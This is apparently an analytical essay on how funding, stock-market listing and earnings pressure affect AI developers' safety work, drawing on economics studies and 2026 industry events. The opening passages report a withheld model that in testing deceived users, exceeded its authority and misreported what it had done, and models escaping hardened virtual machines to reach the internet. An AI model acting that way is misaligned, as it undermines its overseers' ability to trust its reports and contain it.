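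Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October to power ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In testing, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for how it described its work to users. The company planned to make its next models safer instead of releasing this one, although *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay.

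OpenAI had resumed training by October 23, with the models cut off from the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the second pause lasted four weeks at most. In the meantime, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its new defenses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet among the models' findings.

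### What caution cost OpenAI

OpenAI has described the cost several times without giving a total. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". At the end of November it said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). That statement appeared in an essay arguing for shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind. OpenAI therefore had a reason to stress the cost, but the cost may still have been real.

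The few available figures cover only parts of what firms spend on safety. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At the rate OpenAI expects to burn cash in 2026, it would spend $15 million in less than three hours.

Monitoring probably costs a lot more. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. A spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so investors are in effect paying it. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. Monitoring would add 2% to OpenAI's total computing if the monitored work used a tenth of the total, and 10% if it used half.

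The cost of the lost time is harder to estimate, and OpenAI may have been able to recover part of it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that two weeks before the September pause, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Machines that were no longer training models could in principle have served those customers, but OpenAI has not said whether it used them that way.

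### What happened to sales

OpenAI's annualized revenue stalled in the two months after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but the reports suggest causes other than its caution. Forlini's December article, citing The Wall Street Journal, put at least part of the blame on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released afterwards. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Google's new Neon model was also gaining customers.

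The delay could still have contributed. Customers who wanted something new in October had to look elsewhere, and the weeks without training might have made GPT-6.2 worse, but nobody has published evidence for either. Releasing GPT-6.1 might also have driven customers away from OpenAI, because a business has little use for a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Monthly sales figures would help identify the cause. If growth stopped in October, the missing release is a more likely cause. If growth slowed only after GPT-6.2 appeared, that model is a more likely one.

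OpenAI's pause came after a widely reported hacking incident, under rules it had already published, and while lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down. Having cash made the pause affordable, but the pause does not show that OpenAI spent spare money on safety whenever it had some. Axios also reported a run of departures from OpenAI's safety teams in the same period, including its head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers, so the company was losing safety staff while accepting delays for safety.

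Anthropic could have afforded a pause more easily, but in August it said it did not need one, citing a 186-page report on its risks and safeguards. It may have been right, since it had not had an incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. Still, anyone using the two companies' financial accounts to predict which would stop training would probably have chosen the wrong one.

Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but told Axios that market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted. OpenAI's slower growth has since increased that pressure. Its response to the next failed test will be better evidence of how much its cash helps safety than the September pause was, because the company will have more to lose by being cautious.

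### The missing figure

No leading developer is known to publish what share of its budget it spends on safety, so outsiders cannot directly check whether safety spending rises when a developer raises money, or by how much.

The available substitutes for figures on safety spending are poor. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and called on companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. But developers keep much of their safety work unpublished, and a paper can cost almost nothing or require a huge amount of computing. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025. A third of that would have been over $6 billion, and 1% would have been $190 million. Public information does not show which figure is closer to what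 OpenAI spent on safety.

A single percentage would also be easy to manipulate, because a developer could relabel ordinary product testing as safety. A more useful disclosure would separate work customers pay for from work that mainly protects other people, report staff and computing separately, and list the releases the company delayed and for how long. A developer could publish all of this without revealing how its models work.

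### Is money necessary or sufficient?

Firms with money to spare don't always spend it on safety. OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft when it refused chips to its superalignment team, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause twelve days after announcing $30 billion of new funding. The studies of other industries don't contradict this, because they mostly show that firms spend more on safety when a shortage of money ends, often on safety measures that benefit the firm.

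Some precautions don't need outside money. Customers will pay for some, and regulators can force a company to take others even while it loses money, as they did with the airlines. But when a precaution is expensive, protects mainly strangers and is not required by law, a developer can keep paying for it only if it has money to spare. A company with two months of cash would have found it much harder to go four weeks without training.

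The evidence that a shortage of money harms safety is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a surplus helps. Extending a developer's runway from six months to two years might well protect its testing, but a further extension to five years would probably do much less, unless its leaders already wanted to spend the money on safety and had the chips to do it.

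## What happens to unprofitable work when venture funding dries up

A developer can lose its funding through no fault of its own. Venture investment has collapsed several times since the 1980s, and economists have used those collapses to study which companies investors stop funding. Their studies measure bankruptcies and patents rather than safety testing, but the findings are still relevant to safety research, which may also take years to produce results.

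### Companies that start only in good times

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that first raised money between 1985 and 2004. For each one, they counted how many others first raised money in the same quarter. A start-up from a busy quarter (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% for one from a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile).

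Investors in a boom seem to pick riskier companies, not simply worse ones. Among the companies that eventually listed, those funded in busy periods were worth an average of $376 million just before the listing, compared with $200 million for those funded in quiet periods. They also had slightly more patents, and later patents cited theirs about 50% more often.

Booms might also coincide with a supply of risky new ideas. To separate the effect of money from that of ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, but pension funds tend to budget for buyout and venture funds together, so venture funds sometimes receive extra money for reasons unrelated to new technology. That extra money also led them to back riskier start-ups.

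A laboratory that plans years of research before it sells anything can find backers in a boom. When venture funding is scarce, it might never start, and nobody would count the safety research it would have done as a cut.

### Which companies recessions hurt

*How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined 2.68 million American patents from 1976 to 2017. In recessions, the number of early-stage venture deals fell by 30% and the money invested in them by 39%. Later-stage deals did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Patents from early-stage start-ups were normally about three times as likely as other companies' patents to be among the most-cited 1%, but only about twice as likely in recessions.

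Companies that patented in both booms and recessions kept up the quality of their patents, so average quality fell in recessions because different companies were patenting. A later version of the study, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, traces the change to start-up hubs, where investors turned to less innovative companies that were closer to making a profit.

Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession did not contribute to the decline, which is fairly direct evidence that a long runway protects slow research. Having an existing backer also helps. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) notes that investors in a downturn reserve money for companies they already partly own.

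The largest AI developers would count as late-stage companies, so this pattern favors them over a new safety laboratory. But not every downturn follows it. Pianeselli's *How did U.S. venture capital react to the crisis?* found that during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, American venture investors made larger early-stage investments and cut back on later stages.

### Losses somewhere else

When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, many venture firms owned shares in biotechnology and medical companies as well as internet ones. The medical companies could have gained, since venture firms with money left to invest had fewer good alternatives. But a firm with large losses struggles to raise its next fund, so it may hold on to the money it has.

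Townsend (2015), in *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, found that medical companies and others outside information technology generally became less likely to raise more money, especially if their investors had owned many internet companies. Bad investors might have chosen bad companies, so Townsend also compared investors in the same company. Those with more internet holdings were less likely to keep funding it.

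The backers of an AI safety start-up probably own shares in other AI companies. If those shares collapsed, the start-up could lose its funding just as its research began to succeed.

### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

American venture investment roughly halved between 2021 and 2023 as interest rates rose. The big technology companies did not depend on venture funds, but their share prices fell in 2022 and they laid off tens of thousands of people. Several teams that worked on ethics or public harm shrank or disappeared.

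| Company | Cuts across the company | Cuts to teams working on ethics or public harm |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | About half of all staff | All but one member of the AI ethics team; about 15% of trust and safety staff |
| Microsoft, early 2023 | 10,000 jobs, under 5% | The last seven or so members of the ethics and society team, which had about 30 in 2020 |
| Meta, autumn 2022 | 11,000 jobs, 13% | The whole Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen, though Meta said most would do similar work elsewhere |
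| Google, early 2023 | 12,000 jobs, about 6% | About a third of Jigsaw, a unit that works on misinformation and extremism |

These specialist teams did much worse than the rest of their companies, but the comparison is biased because teams that keep their staff don't make the news. Twitter's trust and safety department lost a much smaller share of its people than the company as a whole. Microsoft said in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. Losing seven jobs would cut that total by about 2%, or the full-time staff by roughly 5%, which is close to the company-wide rate of job cuts.

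The companies also kept some of their most expensive unprofitable work. Meta's virtual reality division, Reality Labs, lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023. If each member of the Responsible Innovation team cost $500,000 a year, the whole team cost about as much per year as Reality Labs lost in eight hours. Microsoft confirmed a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI within a week of announcing its layoffs. Executives apparently kept funding work they expected to pay off later, even at a large loss, and cut small teams with no product of their own.

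In 2023 Meta also closed a small group that used AI to predict the structure of proteins. Its former members founded EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million the next year. Roe argues that start-ups pick up the research that large companies drop. That happened here because the research could become a product, but no investor would have paid the Responsible Innovation team to keep reviewing Meta's plans from outside.

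A shortage of money is a poor explanation for these cuts. Microsoft was earning over $70 billion a year. According to the newsletter Platformer, a Microsoft executive told the ethics and society team in October 2022 that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in late 2023, after its profits had recovered, and moved most of the members to generative AI products. Of the four companies, only Twitter was really short of cash, largely because Elon Musk's takeover had left it with about $13 billion of debt.

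### Start-ups that larger companies absorbed

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors rushed back to AI well before the rest of the venture market recovered. Even so, four prominent AI start-ups gave up their original plans or nearly failed in 2024.

| Start-up | Money raised before 2024 | Where staff went | What happened to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | About $1.5bn | Two founders and most of the 70 staff joined Microsoft | Microsoft bought a license as part of a deal reportedly worth $650m |
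| Adept | About $415m | The founders and some of the staff joined Amazon | Amazon bought a license |
| Character.AI | Over $150m | The founders and about 30 of 130 staff joined Google | Google bought a license in a deal reportedly worth $2.7bn |
| Stability AI | Over $100m | Leading researchers left and founded Black Forest Labs | Anyone could still download them |

Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion, came closest to running out of money. Forbes reported that the company expected costs of $153 million and revenue of $11 million in 2023. New investors rescued it with $80 million in June 2024, and its suppliers reportedly forgave more than $100 million of debt. Adept, another AI company, said that if it had carried on, it would have had to focus much of its attention on raising money for its models.

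Inflection had much more choice, because it had raised $1.3 billion only nine months before its founders left. But its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users and earned very little, and further progress would have required billions more. Its case suggests that a company may stop competing well before its cash runs out if its leaders doubt they can raise the next round.

These deals moved researchers to companies with far larger buffers, but the buyers took only people and licenses, not the start-ups' obligations. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, and its duties under that charter stayed with the much smaller company that remained after the Microsoft deal. Character.AI kept its chatbots and their many young users, but lost its founders and began building on other companies' models. In November 2025, it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations, under pressure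 from the courts and the public after parents sued over harm to their children.

The four cases don't show whether careful or careless developers fail first. Inflection had a reputation for a cautious chatbot, while critics attacked Stability AI for releasing an image model that people could easily misuse. The start-ups all had high training costs and too little income to cover them.

### Laboratories with little or no revenue

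Other laboratories have raised far more while selling nothing. Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion by July 2026 and still had no revenue, and 33 people on LinkedIn said they worked there, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Nvidia then invested a reported $5 billion. The money would let the laboratory increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

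A laboratory that raises more money may run out of it sooner if it also spends faster. Suppose a laboratory has $6 billion left and spends $400 million a year on computing and $100 million on everything else, so its money will last 12 years. If it raises another $5 billion and buys ten times as much computing at the same price, it has $11 billion and spends $4.1 billion a year, so its money will last about two years and eight months. It may learn much more in that time, but it will need investors again far sooner.

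Nvidia also gained from the deal. Safe Superintelligence had relied mainly on Google's chips, and 余 (2026) reported in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that Nvidia got rare access to the startup's secret research. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that the company might soon show a product. A release would depart from the company's original plan to sell nothing before superintelligence, but it would not prove that investors had lost patience. Ilya Sutskever had already said in late 2025 that the plan might change, partly because people understand powerful AI better when they can see it.

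OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines in 2025, and the company raised $2 billion within months, before it had a product. It began selling a tool for customizing AI models that October, so it has some revenue. Despite this funding, one co-founder left for Meta in October 2025, and two more left for OpenAI in January 2026. By July 2026, Thinking Machines reportedly also had an arrangement with Nvidia for money and chips.

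Both laboratories show that investors will pay for years of work without profit, but they raised their money during a boom. Townsend's findings suggest that if Nvidia's sales fell sharply, both could lose a major backer, whatever their research had achieved. Their small staffs would help them survive, provided they had not promised to buy too much computing power.

### Would a downturn slow the race?

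A funding shortage affects rivals too. If every developer had to train smaller models and release them less often, none would fall behind by being careful, and safety researchers would have more time to solve problems before the most dangerous models arrived. The formal model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager supports this argument only where safety gets much harder as performance improves.

How much a funding downturn helps safety depends on what developers cut. Suppose a dangerous model is two years away, a method for controlling it is three years away, and progress on both is proportional to spending. Without a downturn, the method would arrive a year late. If a downturn halves spending on new models, the dangerous model would take four years instead of two. The method would then arrive a year early if developers maintained the safety budget. If they halved that budget too, the method would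 take six years and arrive two years late, a year later relative to the model than without the downturn.

The tightening of funding in 2022 and 2023 did not slow AI development. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after Meta announced 11,000 layoffs, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than three weeks after announcing 12,000 job cuts. AI still attracted money while funding was scarce elsewhere, and some companies moved staff and funds into AI from other work.

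A loss of confidence in AI itself would probably slow development more, because training larger models requires new data centers, and lenders would stop financing many of them. Surviving AI companies could rent computers cheaply from data center owners who had lost customers. OpenAI, unlike Alphabet, would have to cut its spending or find new investors when many were afraid to invest. Its leaders would then feel more pressure to release models quickly, even if the industry as a whole had slowed.

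## Do listed firms plan for shorter horizons than private ones?

Kaplan and Roe found little sign of short-termism in economy-wide figures, but these figures cannot show how one company would behave under different owners. Other researchers have compared listed firms with private ones directly. Their results conflict, largely because they studied different kinds of firm and counted different things as investment.

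### Firms matched by size and industry

Few private American companies publish their accounts, so *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) uses a database in which accounting firms record the figures of their unlisted clients without naming them. The database covers more than 400,000 firm-years (each is one firm's figures for one year) between 2001 and 2011. The paper compares these private firms with listed ones of similar size in the same industry.

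*Comparing the Investment Behavior of Public and Private Firms* (2011), an early version of the study, reported that the private firms invested nearly 10% of their total assets each year, compared with 4% for the listed firms. In the final version, private firms also responded about four times as strongly to changes in investment opportunities. If rising demand led a private firm to invest an extra $4 million, a similar listed firm would invest about $1 million more.

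Listed firms might respond less to investment opportunities because of stock market pressure, or because their managers aren't closely watched and prefer a quiet life. To test these explanations, Asker and colleagues compared industries in which share prices react to profit announcements to different degrees. In Stein's model, managers gain more from raising this year's profit when the share price depends on it more heavily. Listed firms responded to opportunities as strongly as private ones where share prices did not react to profit announcements, but less strongly where prices reacted sharply. Private firms behaved the same in both cases. Short-termism would explain this pattern, whereas managers' preference for a quiet life would not.

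The main objection is that the database omits R&D spending, so a listed firm that spent less on buildings and more on research would appear to have cut its investment. The private firms are also unlike AI developers. According to a survey that Asker and colleagues cite, 94% of larger private firms have fewer than ten shareholders, and the controlling shareholder manages 83% of them. Only about 4,000 of roughly six million private American firms had venture funding in 2007. The study therefore mostly compares listed firms with owner-run firms, and provides little evidence about companies that answer to venture funds.

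### Companies that almost listed

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) uses patents to study research directly. Its design deals with the fact that companies choose whether and when to list, a problem that affects most of this literature.

1. Comparing a company before and after its listing can mislead, because companies often list just after a success. Their later work might have been less impressive anyway.
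2. Bernstein therefore compared companies that completed a listing with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. Both groups had reached the point of wanting to list.
3. A company might still withdraw because of bad news about its own research. Bernstein separated out this cause by using movements in the Nasdaq share index while banks were collecting orders for the new shares. A fall in the index makes companies more likely to withdraw, and it has nothing to do with the quality of any one company's laboratory.
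4. Companies that filed just before a rise should otherwise resemble companies that filed just before a fall. If their later patents differ, the likely reason is that more companies in the first group listed.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the last step. Of 100 companies that file to go public before a market rise, 90 complete their listing, and the new patents of all 100 later receive an average of 9 citations each. Of 100 that file before a fall, only 70 list, and the average for all 100 is 9.4 citations. The 20 extra listings in the first group lowered its average by 0.4, so listing reduced those 20 companies' citations by an average of 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2 per patent.

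According to Andrews's (2013) account for Stanford's business school, Bernstein studied patents from nearly 2,000 companies and found that innovation slowed by about 40% after a listing, and that newly listed companies did less ambitious research of their own. The 2011 version of Bernstein's paper reported a 50% fall in novelty.

Part of the decline came from skilled inventors leaving after the listing, and those who stayed produced less valuable work. The companies partly offset the loss by hiring new inventors and buying inventions from outside.

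The design works only if a swing in the Nasdaq affects later patents solely by changing whether a company lists. A falling market could also make it harder for a company to raise money privately, which should have harmed the research of companies that withdrew. Their research was better, so this flaw would probably make the estimate smaller than the true effect.

A more serious limit is that Bernstein's estimate covers only companies that listed because the market was rising and would have withdrawn if it had fallen. Anthropic listed in a weak market, so perhaps it would have listed in almost any market, and the estimate may not apply to it.

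The study also cannot prove that impatient shareholders caused the decline. Inventors may leave because they can sell their shares and no longer need the salary. That could happen at Anthropic, whose employees own a lot of its shares. If its most experienced safety researchers retired or started their own companies, its safety work could get worse even with a larger budget and a patient board.

### Wells that private firms did not drill

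Gilje and Taillard (2016) found nearly the opposite of Asker's result in the natural gas industry. Their paper, *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, examined 74,670 drilling projects in the United States. Gas producers all sell the same product at a market price and hire similar contractors to drill, so listed and private firms have much the same opportunities. When those opportunities improved, private firms responded less than listed ones.

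An earlier version, *Do Public Firms Invest Differently than Private Firms?* (2012), covered 369 private and 88 listed producers from 1997 to 2010. The private firms responded two-thirds less to the gas price. Gilje and Taillard also studied 70 counties where new drilling methods suddenly made shale gas profitable to extract, including only firms already drilling there. Listed firms quickly drilled more, while private firms showed no statistically significant response, even though the gas was under land they already held.

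The likely reason is that private firms had trouble funding expensive projects. An ordinary well cost about $800,000, while a shale well cost between $2.5 million and $5 million. When gas prices rose, private firms drilled more ordinary wells but did not take up the shale projects. Listed firms invested no more than private ones when gas was cheap, so it is unlikely that their managers were investing just to make their firms bigger.

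This is good evidence about access to capital but weak evidence about patience. A well takes about three weeks to drill and produces much of its gas early, so even an impatient shareholder would approve of drilling one. Shareholders in the industry can also change their minds. In 2021 Scott Sheffield, who ran the oil and gas producer Pioneer Natural Resources, warned other producers that shareholders would punish rapid expansion.

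### Research in tax returns

*Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) uses federal tax returns, which avoid two of the problems with Asker's data. Every corporation has to file a return, so the sample represents all American corporations, and the returns include R&D. Listed and private firms invested similar amounts in buildings and equipment, but listed firms spent roughly 50% more on R&D relative to their assets than similar private firms did.

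Listed firms' lead in R&D was smaller where shareholders put more pressure on earnings, but it did not disappear. This partly supports Asker and colleagues, since it suggests that the stock market discourages some long-term spending. The benefits of being listed apparently outweighed this effect.

An earlier version, *The Long and the Short of It* (2019), followed companies as they listed. R&D's share of their total investment rose by 17 percentage points. The increase began immediately and lasted at least ten years.

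That does not prove that listing causes firms to do more research. *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) acknowledges that a company might list because it already plans to do more research and needs the money. Also, the R&D figures come from tax credit claims, so a private firm that did research without claiming the credit would appear to have done none.

Feldman's and Bernstein's findings can both be right, because Feldman and colleagues measured what companies spend on research, while Bernstein measured how original its results are. A listed company could hire twice as many researchers and have them make small improvements to existing products.

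### Industries that need outside money

*Financial dependence and innovation* (Acharya and Xu, 2017) tested whether the effect of listing depends on how much money a company needs. For each industry, Acharya and Xu calculated the share of spending on buildings and equipment that firms could not cover from their own cash flow. A firm that spends $100 million on buildings and equipment and generates $60 million in cash flow would score 0.4. They classed industries with a positive score as dependent on outside finance.

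Acharya and Xu compared 1,717 pairs of listed and private firms, matched by industry and size, from 1994 to 2004. In industries that depended on outside finance, listed firms produced about four more patents a year than private ones, and their patents were more original and drew more citations. In other industries, the two groups did not differ significantly.

A further test compared companies that withdrew a planned listing but later completed it with companies that withdrew for good. In the dependent industries, R&D and patents rose at the companies that later listed. This test resembles Bernstein's but is weaker, because a company might return to the market when its research is going well. Bernstein used market swings to rule out that explanation.

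OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to place on this scale because they rent most of their computing instead of buying it. The typical listed gas producer raised 42% of its capital spending from outside, a score of 0.42, which put the industry in the top fifth. OpenAI would score about 80, because its cash burn in the first quarter of 2026 was about 80 times its spending on buildings and equipment. Anthropic had a cash surplus in the first half of the year, so it would count as independent of outside finance. The two companies' spending commitments are a better guide, and by that measure both need enormous sums.

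### Why the results differ

| Study | Private firms in the comparison | What it measured | Which firms did more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker and colleagues | Mostly firms with a few owners | Investment without R&D | Private |
| Bernstein | Firms that filed to list and withdrew | Originality of patents | Private |
| Gilje and Taillard | Gas producers | Wells drilled | Listed |
| Feldman and colleagues | A representative sample | Physical investment and R&D | Equal on the first, listed on the second |
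| Acharya and Xu | Firms with sales of at least $5 million or public debt | R&D and patents | Listed, where firms need outside money |

Together, the studies suggest that listing makes large projects easier to fund but also puts some pressure on managers to favor early results. Which effect is larger depends on the firm. Companies that could not otherwise afford their best projects gain much more from listing than companies that can fund their plans from their own profits, which gain little but still face the pressure.

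None of these measures is a good proxy for safety. R&D at an AI developer includes training more powerful models, so a listed developer that planned further ahead might also build dangerous systems sooner. The firms studied were also far smaller than Anthropic. The earlier version of Feldman's study left out companies with more than $1 billion in assets, and Anthropic had about $264 billion available after its share sale.

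### Pollution by three kinds of firm

Greenhouse gas emissions are a closer parallel to the harm that concerns AI safety researchers, because almost all of the damage falls on people outside the company. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) linked emissions records from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to the accounts of American companies from 2007 to 2016. It separated private firms owned by private equity funds from independent ones.

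Independent private firms emitted about a third of a standard deviation less than comparable listed firms. On a bell curve, a company that far below the average emits less than about 63% of the others. Independent private firms were also less likely to be penalized by the EPA, but this result was weaker when Shive and Forster matched each private firm to a similar listed one. Firms owned by private equity funds polluted about as much as listed firms.

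That last result matters most for AI developers. Before its listing, Anthropic was private but not independent in this sense, because it had raised tens of billions of dollars from investors who wanted a profit. Like private equity funds, venture funds must eventually sell their stakes, although they rarely control a company outright. If the two kinds of fund affect companies in the same way, a developer would lose most of its freedom to protect outsiders when it first takes venture money, and a later listing would change little.

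Private equity owners pay for some precautions. Shive and Forster cite studies that found restaurants became cleaner and workplaces safer after buyouts, but note that these improvements may have been profitable. Cutting greenhouse gases usually isn't profitable. Of Alder's choices, such owners might fund the check that stops a model from deleting customers' files but not the screening that protects strangers from fraud.

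Listed firms whose share prices reacted more to earnings news polluted more, which fits the short-termism explanation. Firms with more mutual fund ownership polluted less. This is consistent with Condon's argument that investors with broad holdings care about harm to the rest of their portfolio, but it does not prove that the funds caused the difference.

The study's main weakness is its small number of private firms. Only about 11% of the firms with emissions data were private, and only 2.3% belonged to private equity funds, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between those and listed firms. Many of the independent firms were energy cooperatives, which are owned by their customers, who may be willing to give up some profit for cleaner air when a technology founder would not.

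Theory does not settle which owners should be more careful. Shive and Forster mention one model in which shareholders of a listed company feel too little personal responsibility to vote for costly good deeds. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* makes the opposite prediction, that small shareholders want less pollution than large ones because they lose less profit and suffer the same harm. If a precaution costs a company *c* and saves the world's *N* people *b* in total, spread evenly, a shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company gains from it when

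*s* < *b* ÷ (*c* × *N*).

For a precaution that saves ten times what it costs, and a population of eight billion, the limit is about one part in 800 million, or about $1,900 of shares at Anthropic's offer price. Many individual investors probably own less than this, but the founders own far more and can outvote them on most matters.

### Safety grades and ownership

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades AI developers on safety twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts reviewed nine developers on 37 indicators, including testing, safety rules and protection for whistleblowers. A score of 4 is an A and 0 is an F. The table adds each developer's ownership on June 3, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

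| Developer | Score | Grade | Previous grade | Ownership on June 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Private |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Private |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Listed parent |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Listed |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | Listed parent |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Private, through SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | Private |
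| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | Private |

The four developers with public shareholders have an average score of 1.27, and the five private ones average 1.28. The private developers have the two highest scores and the three lowest.

Even this tie depends on the date used to classify the firms. SpaceX and Anthropic have both listed since June. If the same scores are grouped by ownership in December, the listed firms average 1.40 and the private firms 1.03. Moving only Anthropic to the listed group would widen the gap, to 1.55 against 0.93.

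With so few developers and such varied scores, the two averages would have to differ by about 1.4 points, more than a full letter grade, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Even then, ownership might not be the cause. Three of the nine developers are Chinese and one is French, so they work under different laws from the American ones. The grades also partly reward openness, and the five developers that answered the institute's survey received the five highest scores.

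The leading developers' record on their promises is slightly more informative. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development unilaterally, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. Anthropic and OpenAI were private at the time, while Google DeepMind and Meta had public shareholders and could pay for a pause from advertising profits. A shortage of investors' money therefore cannot explain why all four retreated. Rivalry is a better explanation, since all four face the same competitors.

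Anthropic listed in the autumn of 2026 and OpenAI put off its listing, so comparing the two companies' grades before and after Anthropic's listing would resemble Bernstein's design. But OpenAI's own sales had stalled by then, so if it later became less careful than Anthropic, the reason could be weak sales rather than staying private.

### The closest matches for an AI developer

The studies by Gilje and Taillard and by Acharya and Xu are the best guides to investment by a developer that needs vast amounts of capital. They suggest that a listing would help such a developer pay for expensive projects with uncertain results. A new data center, like a shale well, costs more than most private firms can raise. But OpenAI and Anthropic each raised tens of billions of dollars while private, so a listing would relieve a much milder shortage of capital than the gas producers faced.

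Bernstein's study is the best guide to what may happen to the researchers, because it followed innovative companies as they went public. Shive and Forster's is the only one of the six studies that measured harm to outsiders, though in an industry with very different technology and owners.

Asker's study is the hardest to apply to Anthropic, because the company resembles both the listed and the private firms it compares. In the 2011 version, the average chief executive of a listed firm owned 8.4% of the shares, and half owned 1.6% or less. Anthropic's founders control most votes, which makes the company more like the owner-managed private firms in the sample. But its shares trade every day and make up much of its employees' wealth. The founders could outvote impatient shareholders and still worry about the share price when they need to keep their staff.

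## Do earnings targets lead firms to cut safety?

Critics of stock markets usually argue that managers who are about to miss a quarterly profit forecast will cut useful spending to meet it, because they fear for the share price. In Stein's model, managers do this even though shareholders expect it. Accounting researchers have tested whether real managers do it, and whether they cut safety.

### What executives said they would cut

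Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives in late 2003 and interviewed another 20. They asked what a company might do if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said they would delay starting a worthwhile project. Separately, 78% said they would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother, though most of them would accept only a small loss.

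Fewer than one in ten executives would change an accounting assumption to reach the target. Campbell Harvey said in *Survey Finds Profit Pressure Is Leading to Poor Decisions* that executives were "extremely risk-averse" about accounting but comfortable with decisions that sacrificed long-term value. The timing may partly explain this. A 2002 law passed after the Enron scandal made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's accounts, but postponing factory repairs remained legal.

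The survey recorded what executives thought a company might do, and some of the spending they had in mind may have been wasteful. But they had little reason to exaggerate such unflattering behavior. Of the spending in the survey, maintenance is the most closely tied to safety, as BP's refinery explosion showed.

### Injuries at firms that just met the forecast

If managers cut safety to reach an earnings target, the cuts should be most common at firms that only just reach it. Suppose analysts expect a profit of 50 cents a share. A manager heading for 49 cents has a strong reason to cut spending to gain one more cent. A manager heading for 60 cents doesn't need to, and one heading for 35 cents would miss the forecast anyway. Cuts should therefore be unusually common among firms that report 50 to 52 cents.

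Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, applied this reasoning to injury records from the US workplace safety regulator. They had more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the negative consequences of managing to quarterly earnings*. They left out financial firms, where few people get hurt, and regulated companies, where outsiders already oversee safety.

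About one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents, compared with one in 27 at other firms, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is about 417 injuries a year instead of 370. After Caskey and Ozel allowed for other differences between firms, the injury rate was still 5% to 15% higher in periods when a firm just met its forecast.

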